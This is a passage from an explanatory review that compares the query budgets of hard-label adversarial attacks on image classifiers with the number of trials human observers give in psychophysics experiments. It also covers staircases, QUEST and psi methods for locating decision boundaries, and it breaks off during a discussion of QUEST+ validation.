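# Query budgets of black-box attacks on classifiers compared with trial counts in human psychophysics

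## Queries to a classifier and trials with a person

An image classifier assigns a picture to a category, such as "dog" or "garbage truck". Most are neural networks, programs that learn their categories from large collections of labelled photographs. Since 2013 computer scientists have known that a slight, carefully computed change to the pixels can make such a network return a wrong category, often with high confidence. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation, and a procedure for finding one is called an attack. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) show a picture of a bear that a network labels a truck after an adversarial perturbation, although a casual viewer would still plainly see a bear.

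Some attacks need no knowledge of the network's interior. The attacker submits an image, notes the reply, alters the image and submits it again, often thousands of times. Experimenters do something similar in psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures how people's reports depend on physical stimuli. They show a stimulus, record the response and choose the next stimulus. In principle, an experimenter could run such an attack on a human observer. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) repeat a 2015 suggestion by the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte that human vision may also have adversarial weaknesses, peculiar to each observer, and that these stay hidden because it is so hard to target one observer directly in an experiment. Much of the difficulty is that one person gives only hundreds to thousands of answers.

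### Perturbations and their size

A computer represents a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels as a list of 150,528 numbers, the red, green and blue intensities of each pixel. A perturbation is a list of the same length that the attacker adds to the picture. Its ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any single number, so an ℓ∞ limit of ε means that no intensity rises or falls by more than ε. Its ℓ2 size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

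Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, give some reference distances in ℓ2 for pictures of this format, with intensities between 0 and 1. No two pictures can be more than about 388 apart. Typical photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection for training and testing classifiers, are about 130 apart. A change of ℓ2 size 30, spread evenly over the picture, moves every number by about 0.08, or 20 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. A change of the same size could also turn a black patch of 17 by 17 pixels white, which anyone would notice. Moving every number by 4 steps out of 255, a common ℓ∞ limit in tests of networks, gives an ℓ2 size of about 6.

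Every possible picture is a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. The classifier divides that space into regions, one or more for each category, and the decision boundary is the set of points at which the category changes. From a picture x the attacker picks a direction v and moves along it until the label changes. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, write the distance travelled as

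g(v) = min { r > 0 : F(x + r·v) ≠ y },

where F is the classifier, y is the correct label of x and v has length 1. Finding this distance along one fixed direction is a line search. The attack as a whole is a search over directions, and it succeeds when it reaches one in which g(v) is within the permitted perturbation size.

The formula describes an untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong label. A targeted attack requires one particular class t, so the condition becomes F(x + r·v) = t. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) stress in *GuidedRay* that this condition is much more restrictive. Along many directions class t never appears at any distance, and they set g to infinity for those directions.

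### What the attacker receives

In the white-box setting, the attacker has the network's complete design and parameters and can compute its gradient, which measures how much a small increase in each of the image's 150,528 numbers would raise or lower the network's confidence in the correct label. The attacker thus learns from one computation which way to change every pixel.

An attacker without access to the classifier's internals depends on queries, each consisting of one input to the classifier and one reply from it. In a score-based attack, the reply includes the classifier's confidence scores. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a commercial filter for indecent pictures that returned a probability for any image. Scores change gradually, so an attacker can make a tiny alteration and tell from the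 new score whether it helped.

In a hard-label attack, often called a decision-based attack, the classifier returns only its top category. Ilyas and colleagues give the example of Google Photos, which labelled users' pictures without giving scores. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (2018) explains that the quantity the attacker wants to increase is then discontinuous. It changes only at the decision boundary, so after most small alterations to the picture the classifier returns the same label, and the attacker can't tell whether the boundary is any nearer.

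*Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Shukla, Sahu and colleagues, 2021) writes the untargeted attacker's objective as a function with two values, 0 if the label has changed and −1 if it has not. A reply that names one of 1,000 categories could carry up to log₂ 1,000, or about 10, bits of information. An attack with this objective uses only whether the label is still y, so it gets at most one bit per query, however many categories the classifier has. If the attacker is already 99% sure that the label will not change, the reply supplies only 0.08 bits on average. A targeted attacker who checks only whether the label is t also gets a yes or a no, and yes comes up far less often.

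Queries take time and sometimes money. The indecency filter cost at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500, and Ilyas and colleagues estimate that an attack with a million queries would cost about $2,400. Evaluations therefore set a query budget, the maximum number of queries allowed per image. The attack success rate is the share of attacked images for which the attack finds a small enough fooling change within the budget. Shukla and colleagues observed in 2021 that most papers allowed 10,000 or 100,000 queries, and asked what an attacker could do with fewer than 1,000. Yuan and colleagues report results at four budgets between 500 and 5,000. These budgets fall within the human-scale budget of a few hundred to about 10,000 answers from one observer.

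### What a person returns

A trial is one presentation of a stimulus to a person and one recorded response. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) used typical trials to test whether perturbations that fool networks also influence people. The observer looked at a cross for half a second to a second. A picture then appeared, for 63 milliseconds in most sessions, followed by ten high-contrast random patterns of 20 milliseconds each to limit how long the observer could process the picture. The observer had until 2.2 seconds after the last pattern to press one of two buttons, for example "cat" or "dog". Each trial lasted 3 to 3.5 seconds, however quickly the observer answered.

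This is a forced choice, meaning the observer must pick one of the listed answers even when unsure. The list can be longer, as with the nine animal categories Gaziv and colleagues offered. Witton, Talcott and Henning (2017), in *Psychophysical measurements in children*, describe a version common in studies of hearing, in which each trial contains two stimuli and the listener reports which was the target. In a yes/no trial, the observer gets one stimulus and reports whether the target is there. The answer depends partly on how willing the observer is to say yes. *New approaches to the single-interval adjustment matrix yes-no task* expresses this bias as a number c, which is negative for an observer biased towards yes, positive for one biased towards no, and zero for an unbiased one.

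When a judgement is difficult, the same stimulus draws different answers on different trials. Psychophysicists therefore treat a response as the outcome of a chance event and try to estimate its probability. The psychometric function gives that probability at each stimulus strength. For a choice between two stimuli Witton and colleagues use the curve

p(s) = 1 − (1 − γ)·exp(−(k·s/t)^β).

Here s is the stimulus strength, γ is the rate of correct guessing (0.5 with two options) and β sets the steepness. The threshold t is the strength at which p reaches a chosen level, often 75% correct, and k is a constant that makes the curve pass through that level at t. With β = 1, the observer is right on 65% of trials at half the threshold strength, on 75% at threshold and on 87.5% at twice the threshold. A single answer therefore gives rather little information about the threshold.

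When a person categorises a picture of a dog that has been perturbed towards "cat", the probability that they answer "cat" rises from near 0% towards 100% as the perturbation grows. The closest equivalent to a decision boundary is the perturbation strength at which this probability passes 50%. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds* likewise uses 50% as its example of a threshold level for yes/no detection, compared with 75% for a choice between two intervals.

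Some of the variation comes from inside the observer. In experiments for *Object segmentation controls image reconstruction from natural scenes*, observers completed 50 trials and then repeated them in a new order. Because the stimuli were identical, any difference between an observer's two answers had to come from the observer. *Alpha-band phase modulates perceptual sensitivity by changing internal noise and sensory tuning* relies on the same reasoning. People also lapse, answering at random or not at all when their attention fails. According to Witton and colleagues, the lapse rate of trained adults is rarely as high as 5%.

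| | Query to a classifier | Trial with a person |
|---|---|---|
| Reply | A label, with confidence scores in the score-based setting | One of a fixed set of answers, with a confidence rating if the experimenter asks for one |
| Noise | Usually none | Chance variation near the boundary, plus lapses |
| Repeatability | The same input brings the same label, unless the operator adds randomness | The same picture can bring a different answer, and the observer may remember it |
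| Speed | More than 60 a second on one graphics processor | One every 3 to 6 seconds |
| Number available | As many as time, fees and rate limits permit; recent tests allow 500 to 5,000 per image | A few hundred to about 10,000 from one observer |

The query speed is a cautious estimate based on work by Gaziv and colleagues. They computed perturbations for 100 pictures at a time in under five minutes, with at least 200 steps per picture, and each step took more computation than a query. The slower human figure comes from Reznik and colleagues, whose participants completed 203 trials in about 20 minutes at their own pace.

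A forced-choice category judgement is a noisy hard-label query. Reznik and colleagues' participants also marked each answer as certain, hesitating or guessing, which is similar to giving a coarse confidence score. The white-box setting has no human counterpart, because nobody can compute the gradient of a person's answers. An experimenter can instead compute a perturbation on a surrogate model, a network open to inspection that stands in for the observer, and then show people the result. Elsayed, Veerabadran, Gaziv and their respective colleagues all did this.

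### What counts as success against a person

Elsayed and colleagues point out that two common descriptions of an adversarial perturbation cannot apply to people. One requires the perturbation to be invisible, but a person who puts the picture in a different category because of it has seen a difference. The other defines a mistake as disagreement with human judgement, so people could not make one. Elsayed and colleagues instead count an answer as a mistake when it differs from the label people gave the unaltered picture, and they assume the perturbation is too small to change what the picture really shows.

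A changed answer counts as an error only if the perturbation leaves the correct answer unchanged. If someone paints a cat over a picture of a dog, an observer who answers "cat" is right. The limit on perturbation size therefore has to come from some measure other than the changed answer. Elsayed and colleagues allowed each pixel intensity to change by up to 32 steps out of 255, which observers could see but which, they judged, left the category intact for anyone with time to look. When Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit from the cat-and-dog task, observers gave the wrong answer on 13.5% of the perturbed pictures and 8.9% of the control pictures, which carried the same perturbation upside down. Most answers still matched the original picture, though the perturbation may have hidden some useful detail. A brain-imaging study, *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding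 axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025), used a much stricter limit, below the size at which people in a pilot experiment could detect noise.

Gaziv and colleagues' limit is more useful for an attack that aims to change categories. They estimated that random perturbations with an ℓ2 size of up to 30 leave people's category reports stable. Blending in part of a photograph from another category, within the same limit, did not move reports towards that category. But perturbations of that size from a suitable surrogate model led people to abandon the original category in about 90% of reports and to choose a prescribed category in 60%, against about 11% by chance. The limit rules out crude repainting, the experimenter can fix it before the attack starts, and it is in the same units as many attacks on networks. It does not guarantee a subtle change, as the white patch of 17 by 17 pixels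 shows, and the perturbed images can be seen as simply new pictures made within a small ℓ2 limit.

The reported category must also change; a shift in preference is not enough. Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two versions of one picture and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat. Perturbations of 2 to 16 steps out of 255 moved these choices by a few percentage points in the direction that the networks predicted. This is good evidence that the perturbations influence people, but the effect could occur without anyone mistaking one category for another.

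One wrong answer is not enough to show that a perturbation fooled an observer, because an observer who lapses on 5% of trials and then guesses between two labels will give about 25 wrong answers in 1,000 trials with no perturbation. A reasonable criterion for a single observer is that the perturbation stays within a limit such as ℓ2 ≤ 30, and that the observer, who reliably names the unaltered picture correctly, gives a different category for the altered one on more than half of repeated presentations. In a targeted attack, that category must be the one the attacker chose.

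Psychophysicists have long had to work with few answers, so they use adaptive methods such as staircases, which set the strength of the next stimulus based on the last responses. Can these methods make up for a person answering far fewer queries than a classifier? If not, what attack success rate should an experimenter expect from a few hundred to 10,000 human answers?

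## How many answers a person gives, and how much each tells

How much an experimenter can learn from one observer depends on how many answers the person will give and how much information each answer carries. Published experiments show fairly well how many answers to expect. The information in an answer cannot exceed a limit set only by the number of responses the person can choose from, and it is usually well below that limit.

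### Trials per hour and per study

People judge roughly 600 to 1,200 pictures an hour. Elsayed and colleagues' trials ran at 1,000 to 1,200 an hour without breaks, while Reznik and colleagues' participants judged about 600. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) had online workers sort photographs into ten categories as quickly and accurately as they could. The workers averaged 15 minutes for 200 pictures, or 800 an hour.

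A single measurement can use up most of the answers a person gives in an hour. Witton and colleagues estimate that an accurate psychometric function may take more than 100 trials at each of at least five stimulus strengths. Those trials, at least 500 in total, would take most of an hour at the slower pace and describe one person's responses along one line through the space of pictures. An experimenter who wants only the threshold needs fewer trials but learns only one point on that line.

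Some studies test people over several days. Horiuchi and Nagai (2024), in *Color discrimination repetition distorts color representations*, trained 17 people to notice small colour differences. On each trial, the observer looked for the one circle that differed slightly in colour and chose from four possible answers. Each observer completed 220 trials a day for five days, or 1,100 in total, and each day's trials gave one threshold. In a second experiment, which people did at home on a laptop, the total was 1,600 trials.

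Longer experiments are traditional in psychophysics, and another colour study ran to about 6,000 trials. Rouder and Mehrvarz (2026), in *Random-effects psychophysics for studying individual differences in perception and cognition*, describe the traditional design as many trials from a few people, who work for several hours, sometimes over a period of weeks. At 750 trials an hour, the top of the human-scale budget, 10,000 answers, takes a little over 13 hours, which is demanding for an observer but within this tradition.

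A long experiment can also change the person. Horiuchi and Nagai's observers practised on a pink and became better at detecting the colour difference over the five days. Before and after training, they also judged whether various hues looked more orange or more pink, and more pink or more purple. Most of these boundaries shifted towards the practised colour, so the observers called a narrower range of hues pink after training. The first experiment had no untrained group for comparison, and Horiuchi and Nagai accept that people may have changed how they used the colour names rather than how the colours looked to them. Either change would be a problem for an attacker, because a person's boundary may move during the search for it, whereas querying an ordinary classifier doesn't move its decision boundary.

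### A year of answers from one person

The Natural Scenes Dataset gives a good idea of the most trials one person will complete. Allen, St-Yves and colleagues (2022) describe it in *A massive 7T fMRI dataset to bridge cognitive neuroscience and artificial intelligence*. They scanned the brains of eight people who each looked at 9,000 to 10,000 photographs, and planned to show each photograph three times. Each person completed 22,000 to 30,000 trials in 30 to 40 sessions over a year, and on every trial reported whether the picture had appeared at any earlier point in the experiment.

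According to *Unveiling the functional specialisation of human white matter circuits with naturalistic stimuli*, which reuses the data, each picture stayed on screen for 3 seconds, followed by a 1-second gap. Runs of 75 such slots included 12 blanks. *Re-expression of CA1 and entorhinal activity patterns preserves temporal context memory* reports that a session had 12 runs and 750 picture trials. The average participant gave 26,625 answers in 35.5 hours of scanning, or 750 an hour.

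Allen and colleagues report that every participant responded on more than 99% of trials on average, and on at least 96% in every session. But they had picked these eight from 14 candidates after a trial session, partly because they performed the task well and kept still, and they paid bonuses during the year. They also chose the memory task partly to make the experiment tolerable. An attack would ask for thousands of judgements about slightly different versions of the same dog, and few people would probably keep up a 99% response rate through that. The dataset is good evidence of how many answers a willing person can give, but weaker evidence of how many they would give in an attack.

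Even these participants answered much more slowly than a classifier. At 60 queries a second, a network returns 26,625 labels in about seven and a half minutes. An attack that needs a million queries would take one of Allen and colleagues' participants more than 37 years.

Some published trial counts are larger than the number of answers people gave, because people can look at pictures without answering questions about them. In *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets*, Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) report 27,048 trials for each of four people whose brains' magnetic fields they recorded. Participants saw a new picture about every 1.5 seconds and had to respond only to occasional artificial images, which made up 2,400 of the trials. The other 24,648 trials produced brain recordings but no judgement of what the picture showed.

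### Pooling answers from many people

Crowdsourcing removes the limit on the total number of answers. Peterson and colleagues collected 511,400 answers about 10,000 small photographs, an average of 51 per photograph. They recruited 2,571 people, gave each of them 200 pictures, and dropped 14 who failed too many checks with obvious images. Hebart and colleagues gathered 4.70 million answers from 12,340 people by showing three objects side by side and asking which was the odd one out. Half of the responses took less than 2.8 seconds. Hebart and colleagues discarded a larger share of their data, almost 15% of the answers they had collected, mostly because workers had responded too fast or too repetitively.

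Money is not the main obstacle to using a crowd. Peterson and colleagues paid $1.50 for 200 answers, or $7.50 per 1,000, and Hebart and colleagues paid $5 per 1,000. These prices are two to three times what Ilyas and colleagues quoted for the commercial indecency filter. At these rates, 10,000 answers about one picture would cost $50 to $75, excluding the platform's fees and any rise in wages since then.

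The crowd's total combines answers from many people. The average contributor to Hebart and colleagues' dataset gave about 380 answers, and Peterson and colleagues' workers gave 200 each, so an attack on any one contributor would have fewer answers to use than a person could give in an hour. An attack that uses the whole total targets an average observer, who may not resemble anyone in the crowd.

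For example, suppose that half of a group switch from "dog" to "cat" when a perturbation reaches size 10, and the other half when it reaches size 20. At size 15, the pooled answers split evenly, as they would if the picture lay on everyone's decision boundary, even though each person may give the same answer every time. Peterson and colleagues' data cannot distinguish this case from one in which everyone is unsure, because each answer to a given photograph came from a different person. With only 51 answers, an even split also has a standard error of 7 percentage points.

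Hebart and colleagues measured how much people differ. They showed some workers the same three objects twice, at least 16 trials apart, and estimated that a person's choice could be predicted at best about 86% of the time from their own earlier choice and about 68% of the time from other people's choices. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. The 86% is probably too high, because some workers may have remembered their first answer. Even so, a good part of what looks like noise in pooled answers seems to be stable disagreement between people, which collecting more answers does not remove. Hebart and colleagues' model of perceived similarity predicted 64.6% of choices with 1.46 million answers and 64.1% with 4.70 million.

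People probably disagree more in the odd-one-out task, where they decide for themselves what counts as similar, than when they name a clear photograph of a dog. But an adversarial perturbation is meant to make a picture's category doubtful, and people may well disagree about such pictures. If Kriegeskorte is right that each observer has weaknesses of their own, pooling answers across people will average those weaknesses away. A crowd is better suited to finding perturbations that affect people in general.

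A hierarchical model pools people's answers but still estimates a separate threshold for each person. It assumes that all the thresholds come from one population, so it moves each person's estimate slightly towards the group's mean, and further when that person has given few answers. Rouder and Mehrvarz tested this on 50 simulated observers who had to identify a briefly shown stimulus. With 30 trials per observer, the usual method missed the true threshold by 4.96 milliseconds on average, and the hierarchical model missed it by 4.12. If errors shrink with the square root of the number of trials, the usual method would need about 13 more trials per person to match the hierarchical model.

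The gain is modest and depends on a strong assumption. In Rouder and Mehrvarz's model, everyone's psychometric function has the same shape, and only its position varies from person to person. This assumption is sensible for measuring thresholds in a fixed task. But an attacker needs to know which of an enormous number of directions works best on one person, and a group's mean helps only if similar directions work on most people.

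### The information in one answer

If a person can choose among m responses, one answer carries at most log₂ m bits. The limit is 1 bit for "cat or dog", 2 bits for four options and about 3.2 bits for the nine animal categories that Gaziv and colleagues offered. An answer reaches the limit only if all m responses are equally likely beforehand and the picture alone determines which one the person gives.

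An answer about an ordinary photograph carries far less information than the number of categories would allow. Peterson and colleagues chose pictures of only 32 by 32 pixels partly because people make so few errors on sharp photographs that a few responses reveal little. Suppose 95% of answers name one category and the rest are spread evenly over nine others. Each answer then carries at most 0.44 bits, compared with 3.3 bits if all ten categories were equally likely. Extra categories also don't help an attack that only checks whether the original label has changed.

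An experiment can also offer more options by showing several stimuli and asking which one has some property. Vancleef, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Two choices good, four choices better*, tested this on children's stereoacuity, the ability to see depth from small differences between the two eyes' images. One group of 49 children chose which of two patterns had a square standing out from it, and another group of 43 chose from four. Thirty trials with four patterns gave thresholds about as precise as 60 trials with two. Each four-pattern trial took longer, 4.5 seconds instead of 3.4, but the whole measurement took 135 seconds instead of 206.

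Four patterns require fewer trials than two because a child who sees nothing is right only a quarter of the time with four, compared with half the time with two. A correct answer with four patterns is therefore better evidence that the child saw the square. In this experiment the saving in trials happened to match the 2-to-1 ratio of maximum bits per answer, but this isn't a general rule. Vancleef and colleagues cite an experiment on contrast in which four alternatives made measurement 3.5 times as efficient for inexperienced observers. They also cite work in which ten alternatives did better than two, four, eight or sixteen, so at some point the extra time people need to inspect more options outweighs the benefit.

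**Confidence ratings.** With Reznik and colleagues' three levels of confidence, a choice between two categories has six possible responses, so the limit on information per answer rises from 1 bit to about 2.6. Ratings would help an attacker most if confidence fell before the category changed, because the attacker could then tell that a perturbation was helping while the observer still answered "dog". Ratings add very little if the observer is certain about everything except pictures right at the boundary.

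Ratings also drift. Motoyoshi (2020) points out in *Adaptive comparison matrix* that people who rate stimuli on a numerical scale cannot know at the start what range they will see, so their standard easily changes from trial to trial. A rating of "hesitating" may therefore mean something different on the fifth day than on the first.

Comparisons between stimuli avoid that difficulty. In Motoyoshi's method, the observer sees several stimuli at once and picks the one with the most of some quality, such as gloss. The chosen stimulus disappears and the observer picks again from the rest. A computer uses all the choices so far to select the next set, favouring rarely tested stimuli and pairs whose order is still uncertain.

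With eight stimuli on screen, the first pick settles seven comparisons, since the chosen stimulus beats each of the others. It carries at most 3 bits, not 7, because there are only eight possible picks. Ranking all eight takes seven picks and can produce 40,320 orders, so it carries at most 15.3 bits, or 2.2 per pick on average. Later picks give less information because fewer stimuli remain. Consistent with this, the method in Motoyoshi's simulations needed about 1.6 times as many responses when the observer ranked every set completely from the beginning as when the observer made one pick per set at first and ranked more of each set later.

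Comparing 100 stimuli in pairs involves 4,950 pairs, and an experimenter would normally show each pair more than once. In the simulations, 120 to 150 trials, counting each pick as one, were enough to place 100 stimuli on a scale that correlated at 0.95 with the true one. Choosing the sets at random took roughly five times as many trials. Motoyoshi regards these counts as a lower limit for real experiments, since the simulated stimuli were evenly spaced and the observer's noise was moderate. His human observers used an earlier, less efficient version of the method to judge the glossiness of 60 pictures, and gave between 450 and 3,000 responses at about 1.1 seconds per pick.

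This format could be useful in an attack. An experimenter could show eight perturbed versions of a dog and ask which looks most like a cat. The observer can choose even when all eight are plainly dogs, so the answer may be informative even far from the decision boundary, where a category label would not change. Motoyoshi mentions that he is adapting the method to generate the strongest stimulus during the experiment, which is close to what an attacker wants. But when the candidates are hard to tell apart, picks become unreliable and slow, sometimes taking 5 to 10 seconds. If a perturbation shifts choices between two pictures as little as Veerabadran and colleagues' did, with, say, 53% going the predicted way, each answer gives less than 0.003 bits of information about which picture has the perturbation.

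**Continuous tracking.** An observer can also respond without separate trials, for example by following a moving target with a cursor. A computer can record the cursor's position many times a second, so data accumulate much faster than with button presses. The information isn't limited by a fixed number of response options, but successive positions are far from independent, because the hand moves smoothly and lags behind the eye. Counting every position as an answer would greatly exaggerate the budget.

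Tracking works well for measuring position, but a category has no position on the screen to follow. The nearest equivalent would be to let a perturbation grow and shrink continuously while the observer holds down a button whenever the picture looks like a cat. After allowing for reaction time, that might quickly locate the category boundary in one direction, but it would not show which of the many other directions to try.

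### Four sizes of budget

A person's two-choice answer carries at most 1 bit of information, as does a network's reply to a hard-label attack that checks only whether the label has changed. The upper limit for 10,000 human answers is therefore the same as for 10,000 such queries. In practice, chance variation in human answers reduces the information they carry. The table shows the limits before that loss for one session, one long study, the largest single-observer dataset and pooled crowds, along with the top of the human-scale budget.

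| Budget | Trials | Possible answers | Maximum bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session of an hour | 600 to 1,200 | 2 | 600 to 1,200 |
| One long study, as run by Horiuchi and Nagai | 1,100 to 1,600 | 4 | 2,200 to 3,200 |
| Top of the human-scale budget, about 13 hours | 10,000 | 2 | 10,000 |
| Largest single-observer dataset, by Allen and colleagues | 22,000 to 30,000 | 2 | 22,000 to 30,000 |
| Pooled crowd naming photographs, by Peterson and colleagues | 511,400 | 10 | 1.7 million |
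| Pooled crowd choosing the odd one out, by Hebart and colleagues | 4.70 million | 3 | 7.4 million |

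## Locating a boundary along one line: bisection and staircases

A hard-label attack has to repeatedly measure g(v), the distance at which the label changes along a direction v. Each measurement takes a handful of queries to a classifier. The equivalent in a person is measuring a threshold, which psychophysicists have tried for decades to do in as few trials as possible.

### Bisection with a classifier

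Suppose a classifier labels a picture "dog", but labels it "cat" after the attacker moves it 64 units of ℓ2 distance along v. The boundary lies between 0 and 64, so the attacker queries the midpoint, 32. If the reply is "cat", the boundary lies between 0 and 32, and if it is "dog", between 32 and 64. Bisection repeats this step on each new interval. With the boundary at 23.4, the first six queries are at 32, 16, 24, 20, 22 and 23, and leave an interval from 23 to 24. Four more shrink it to 0.06 units, because ten queries divide the starting range by 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

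If the boundary is initially equally likely to be anywhere in the range, "cat" and "dog" are equally likely replies at each midpoint, so each reply provides one full bit of information. No other method based on yes/no replies can do better on average.

Bisection can still miss the nearest boundary if the label changes more than once along the line. If the label changes from "dog" to "cat" at 10, back to "dog" at 20 and to "cat" again at 40, the query at 32 returns "dog" and the search ends at 40, although g(v) is 10.

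Bisection also needs every reply to be right, because the attacker never goes back to a discarded half. If each answer has only a 75% chance of being right, all ten will be right in only 5.6% of searches. Asking each question 23 times and taking the majority answer raises the chance of ten correct decisions to 95%, but takes 230 trials. Psychophysical methods do better by letting later answers correct earlier ones.

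### Up-down staircases

In the simplest staircase, the experimenter picks a starting strength and a step size. After the observer answers "cat", the next picture has a weaker perturbation, and after "dog" a stronger one. A run might start at 40 with steps of 8, and use steps of 4 after the first change of direction:

| Trial | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | 40 | 32 | 24 | 28 | 24 | 20 | 24 | 28 |
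| Answer | cat | cat | dog | cat | cat | dog | dog | cat |

The observer gave different answers to strength 24 on trials 3, 5 and 7. In bisection, one of those answers would have sent the search permanently in the wrong direction, but the staircase corrected for it over the next few trials. The staircase changed direction at 24, 28, 20 and 28. These turning points are called reversals, and their average, 25, is the threshold estimate.

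This one-up one-down rule settles around the strength at which the observer answers "cat" 50% of the time, because a step up and a step down are equally likely there. At a strength where the observer answers "cat" 80% of the time, four steps in five go down, so the strength tends to fall. It tends to rise where the observer answers "cat" only 20% of the time.

Other staircase rules settle at different probabilities. In a two-down one-up staircase, the strength falls only after two successive answers of the chosen kind and rises after any other answer. If p is the probability of that kind of answer, the chance of a step down is p². The staircase settles where steps down and up are equally likely, so p² = 0.5 and p = 0.707. *Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics* (Levitt, 1971) is the standard reference for such rules. By the same reasoning, requiring three answers in a row gives 79.4%,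 and lecture slides by Tan and Pizlo give 84.1% for four.

Experiments with two stimuli per trial need one of the higher levels. Guessing is already right half the time, so a one-up one-down staircase, which targets 50%, would let the stimulus fade to nothing. A 50% target is sensible when an observer names the category of a single picture. An attacker who wants a more reliable perturbation could use the two-down rule, which settles where the perturbation fools the observer on 71% of trials.

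Short staircases can be badly biased. Witton and colleagues simulated an observer with a true threshold of 10, starting each run at 30 and changing the strength by about 12% per step. The two-down one-up rule gave an average estimate of 16.8 after 10 reversals, 14.1 after 20 and 10.6 after 100. Twenty reversals took 67 trials on average, and the individual estimates had a standard deviation of 3.6. Steps of about 26% lowered the average after 20 reversals to 12.0, with slightly more scatter. The three-down one-up rule, which targets a higher point on the curve, gave 10.3 with a standard deviation of 1.9, but took 146 trials.

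Much of this bias comes from starting too high and averaging in reversals made on the way down. An attacker comparing two directions should therefore use the same starting point, step size and number of reversals for both. Even then, the bias is larger when the threshold is higher or the psychometric function is shallower. In the 20-reversal simulation, a shallower function raised the average estimate from 14.1 to 19.3, and a steeper one lowered it to 10.2.

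Lapses also raised the estimates in Witton and colleagues' simulations, to 15.3 when the observer guessed on 5% of trials and to 16.5 at 10%. If this carried over to an attack, directions tested late in a session, when the observer was tired, would look worse than those tested early. A one-up one-down staircase on category names should be less affected, because an observer who guesses evenly between "cat" and "dog" still gives each answer half the time at the boundary, which leaves the 50% point where it was. The 50% point does move if the observer tends to press the same button whenever their attention fails.

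### QUEST, psi and QUEST+

An ordinary staircase picks the next strength from the last one or few answers. Bayesian methods use all of them. They assume a shape for the psychometric function, assign a probability to every candidate threshold t, and update these probabilities after each answer to a stimulus of strength x:

P(t | answer) = P(t) · P(answer | x, t) / Σ P(t′) · P(answer | x, t′),

where the sum runs over all candidates t′. A candidate gains probability if it made the observed answer likely. The probabilities before any trial are the prior, and those after an answer are the posterior.

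For a small example, take five candidates, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, each with a probability of 20%. Let the probability of answering "cat" be

p(x, t) = 1 / (1 + 3^(−(x − t)/10)).

This is 50% at the threshold, 75% at 10 units above it and 90% at 20 above. The first trial uses a strength of 30, the average of the candidates, and the observer answers "cat". That answer had a 90% chance if the threshold is 10 and only a 10% chance if it is 50, so the lower candidates gain. The average falls to 21.6, and the next trial uses 20, the nearest strength available. Three answers give the following probabilities:

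| | t = 10 | t = 20 | t = 30 | t = 40 | t = 50 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any trial | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 30.0 |
| After "cat" at 30 | 36% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 4% | 21.6 |
| After "dog" at 20 | 17% | 29% | 29% | 17% | 7% | 26.9 |
| After "cat" at 30 | 27% | 38% | 25% | 8% | 1% | 21.7 |

After three noisy answers, the most likely of the five candidates has a probability of only 38%, whereas three noise-free answers would have been enough to identify the correct one.

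The example follows QUEST, an early and widely used method by Andrew Watson and Denis Pelli. As *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience* explains, QUEST places each trial at the current estimate of the threshold. It estimates only the threshold, so the experimenter has to fix the other parameters of the psychometric function in advance. For a test of smell, *Estimation of Olfactory Sensitivity Using a Bayesian Adaptive Method* set the steepness parameter to 3.5, the rate of correct guessing to one third and the lapse parameter to 0.01. The prior for the threshold was a bell curve centred on the starting concentration.

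The psi method, by Leonid Kontsevich and Christopher Tyler, estimates the steepness as well as the threshold. It also has a different rule for choosing the next stimulus, which Livesey and Livesey (2016), in *Validation of a Bayesian Adaptive Estimation Technique in the Stop-Signal Task*, describe step by step. For each strength that could come next, the computer works out how likely each answer is and what the posterior would be after it. It then measures the uncertainty in each posterior by its entropy, H = −Σ P log₂ P, and selects the strength with the lowest expected entropy. This is the same as maximising the expected information gain, which Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *ALINE*, write in a general form. For two answers it becomes

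EIG(x) = H(now) − [P("cat" | x) · H(after "cat") + P("dog" | x) · H(after "dog")].

Before the first trial in the example, H is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. A trial at strength 30 has an expected gain of 0.29 bit, compared with 0.16 bit at strength 50, where the observer would probably answer "cat". When steepness is also unknown, the best strength is often somewhat above or below the likely threshold. Exactly at the threshold, the chance of a "cat" answer is 50% however steep the curve is, so a trial there gives no information about steepness.

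QUEST+ extends this approach to more than two possible answers and to further unknowns, such as the lapse rate. An experimenter could therefore use it with the confidence ratings that Reznik and colleagues collected, given a good model of how those ratings depend on perturbation strength.

These methods depend on the experimenter's assumptions. Livesey and Livesey allowed for errors unrelated to the stimulus on 4% of trials, because otherwise a single slip on an easy trial could shift the estimate a lot. They also simulated cases where the true value lay outside the range of candidates. The psi method then settled on a wrong value inside the range, and more trials could not correct it. The same problem can arise in a targeted attack, because the chosen category may never appear along a given direction. A Bayesian method that considers only thresholds from 0 to 64 would still return an estimate,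 so the experimenter should include some trials at the far end to check that the category appears.

### How many trials people need

*Empirical validation of QUEST+ in PSE and JND estimations in visual discrimination* (Paire, Hillairet de Boisferon and Paeye, 2022) is the most relevant validation study because it measured 50% points in human observers. In one experiment, people judged whether a disk was smaller or larger than a reference disk. In another, they judged whether a striped patch tilted left or right of a reference, and in a third, which of two patches appeared first. After outliers were excluded, the analysis covered 20 or 21 people per experiment.

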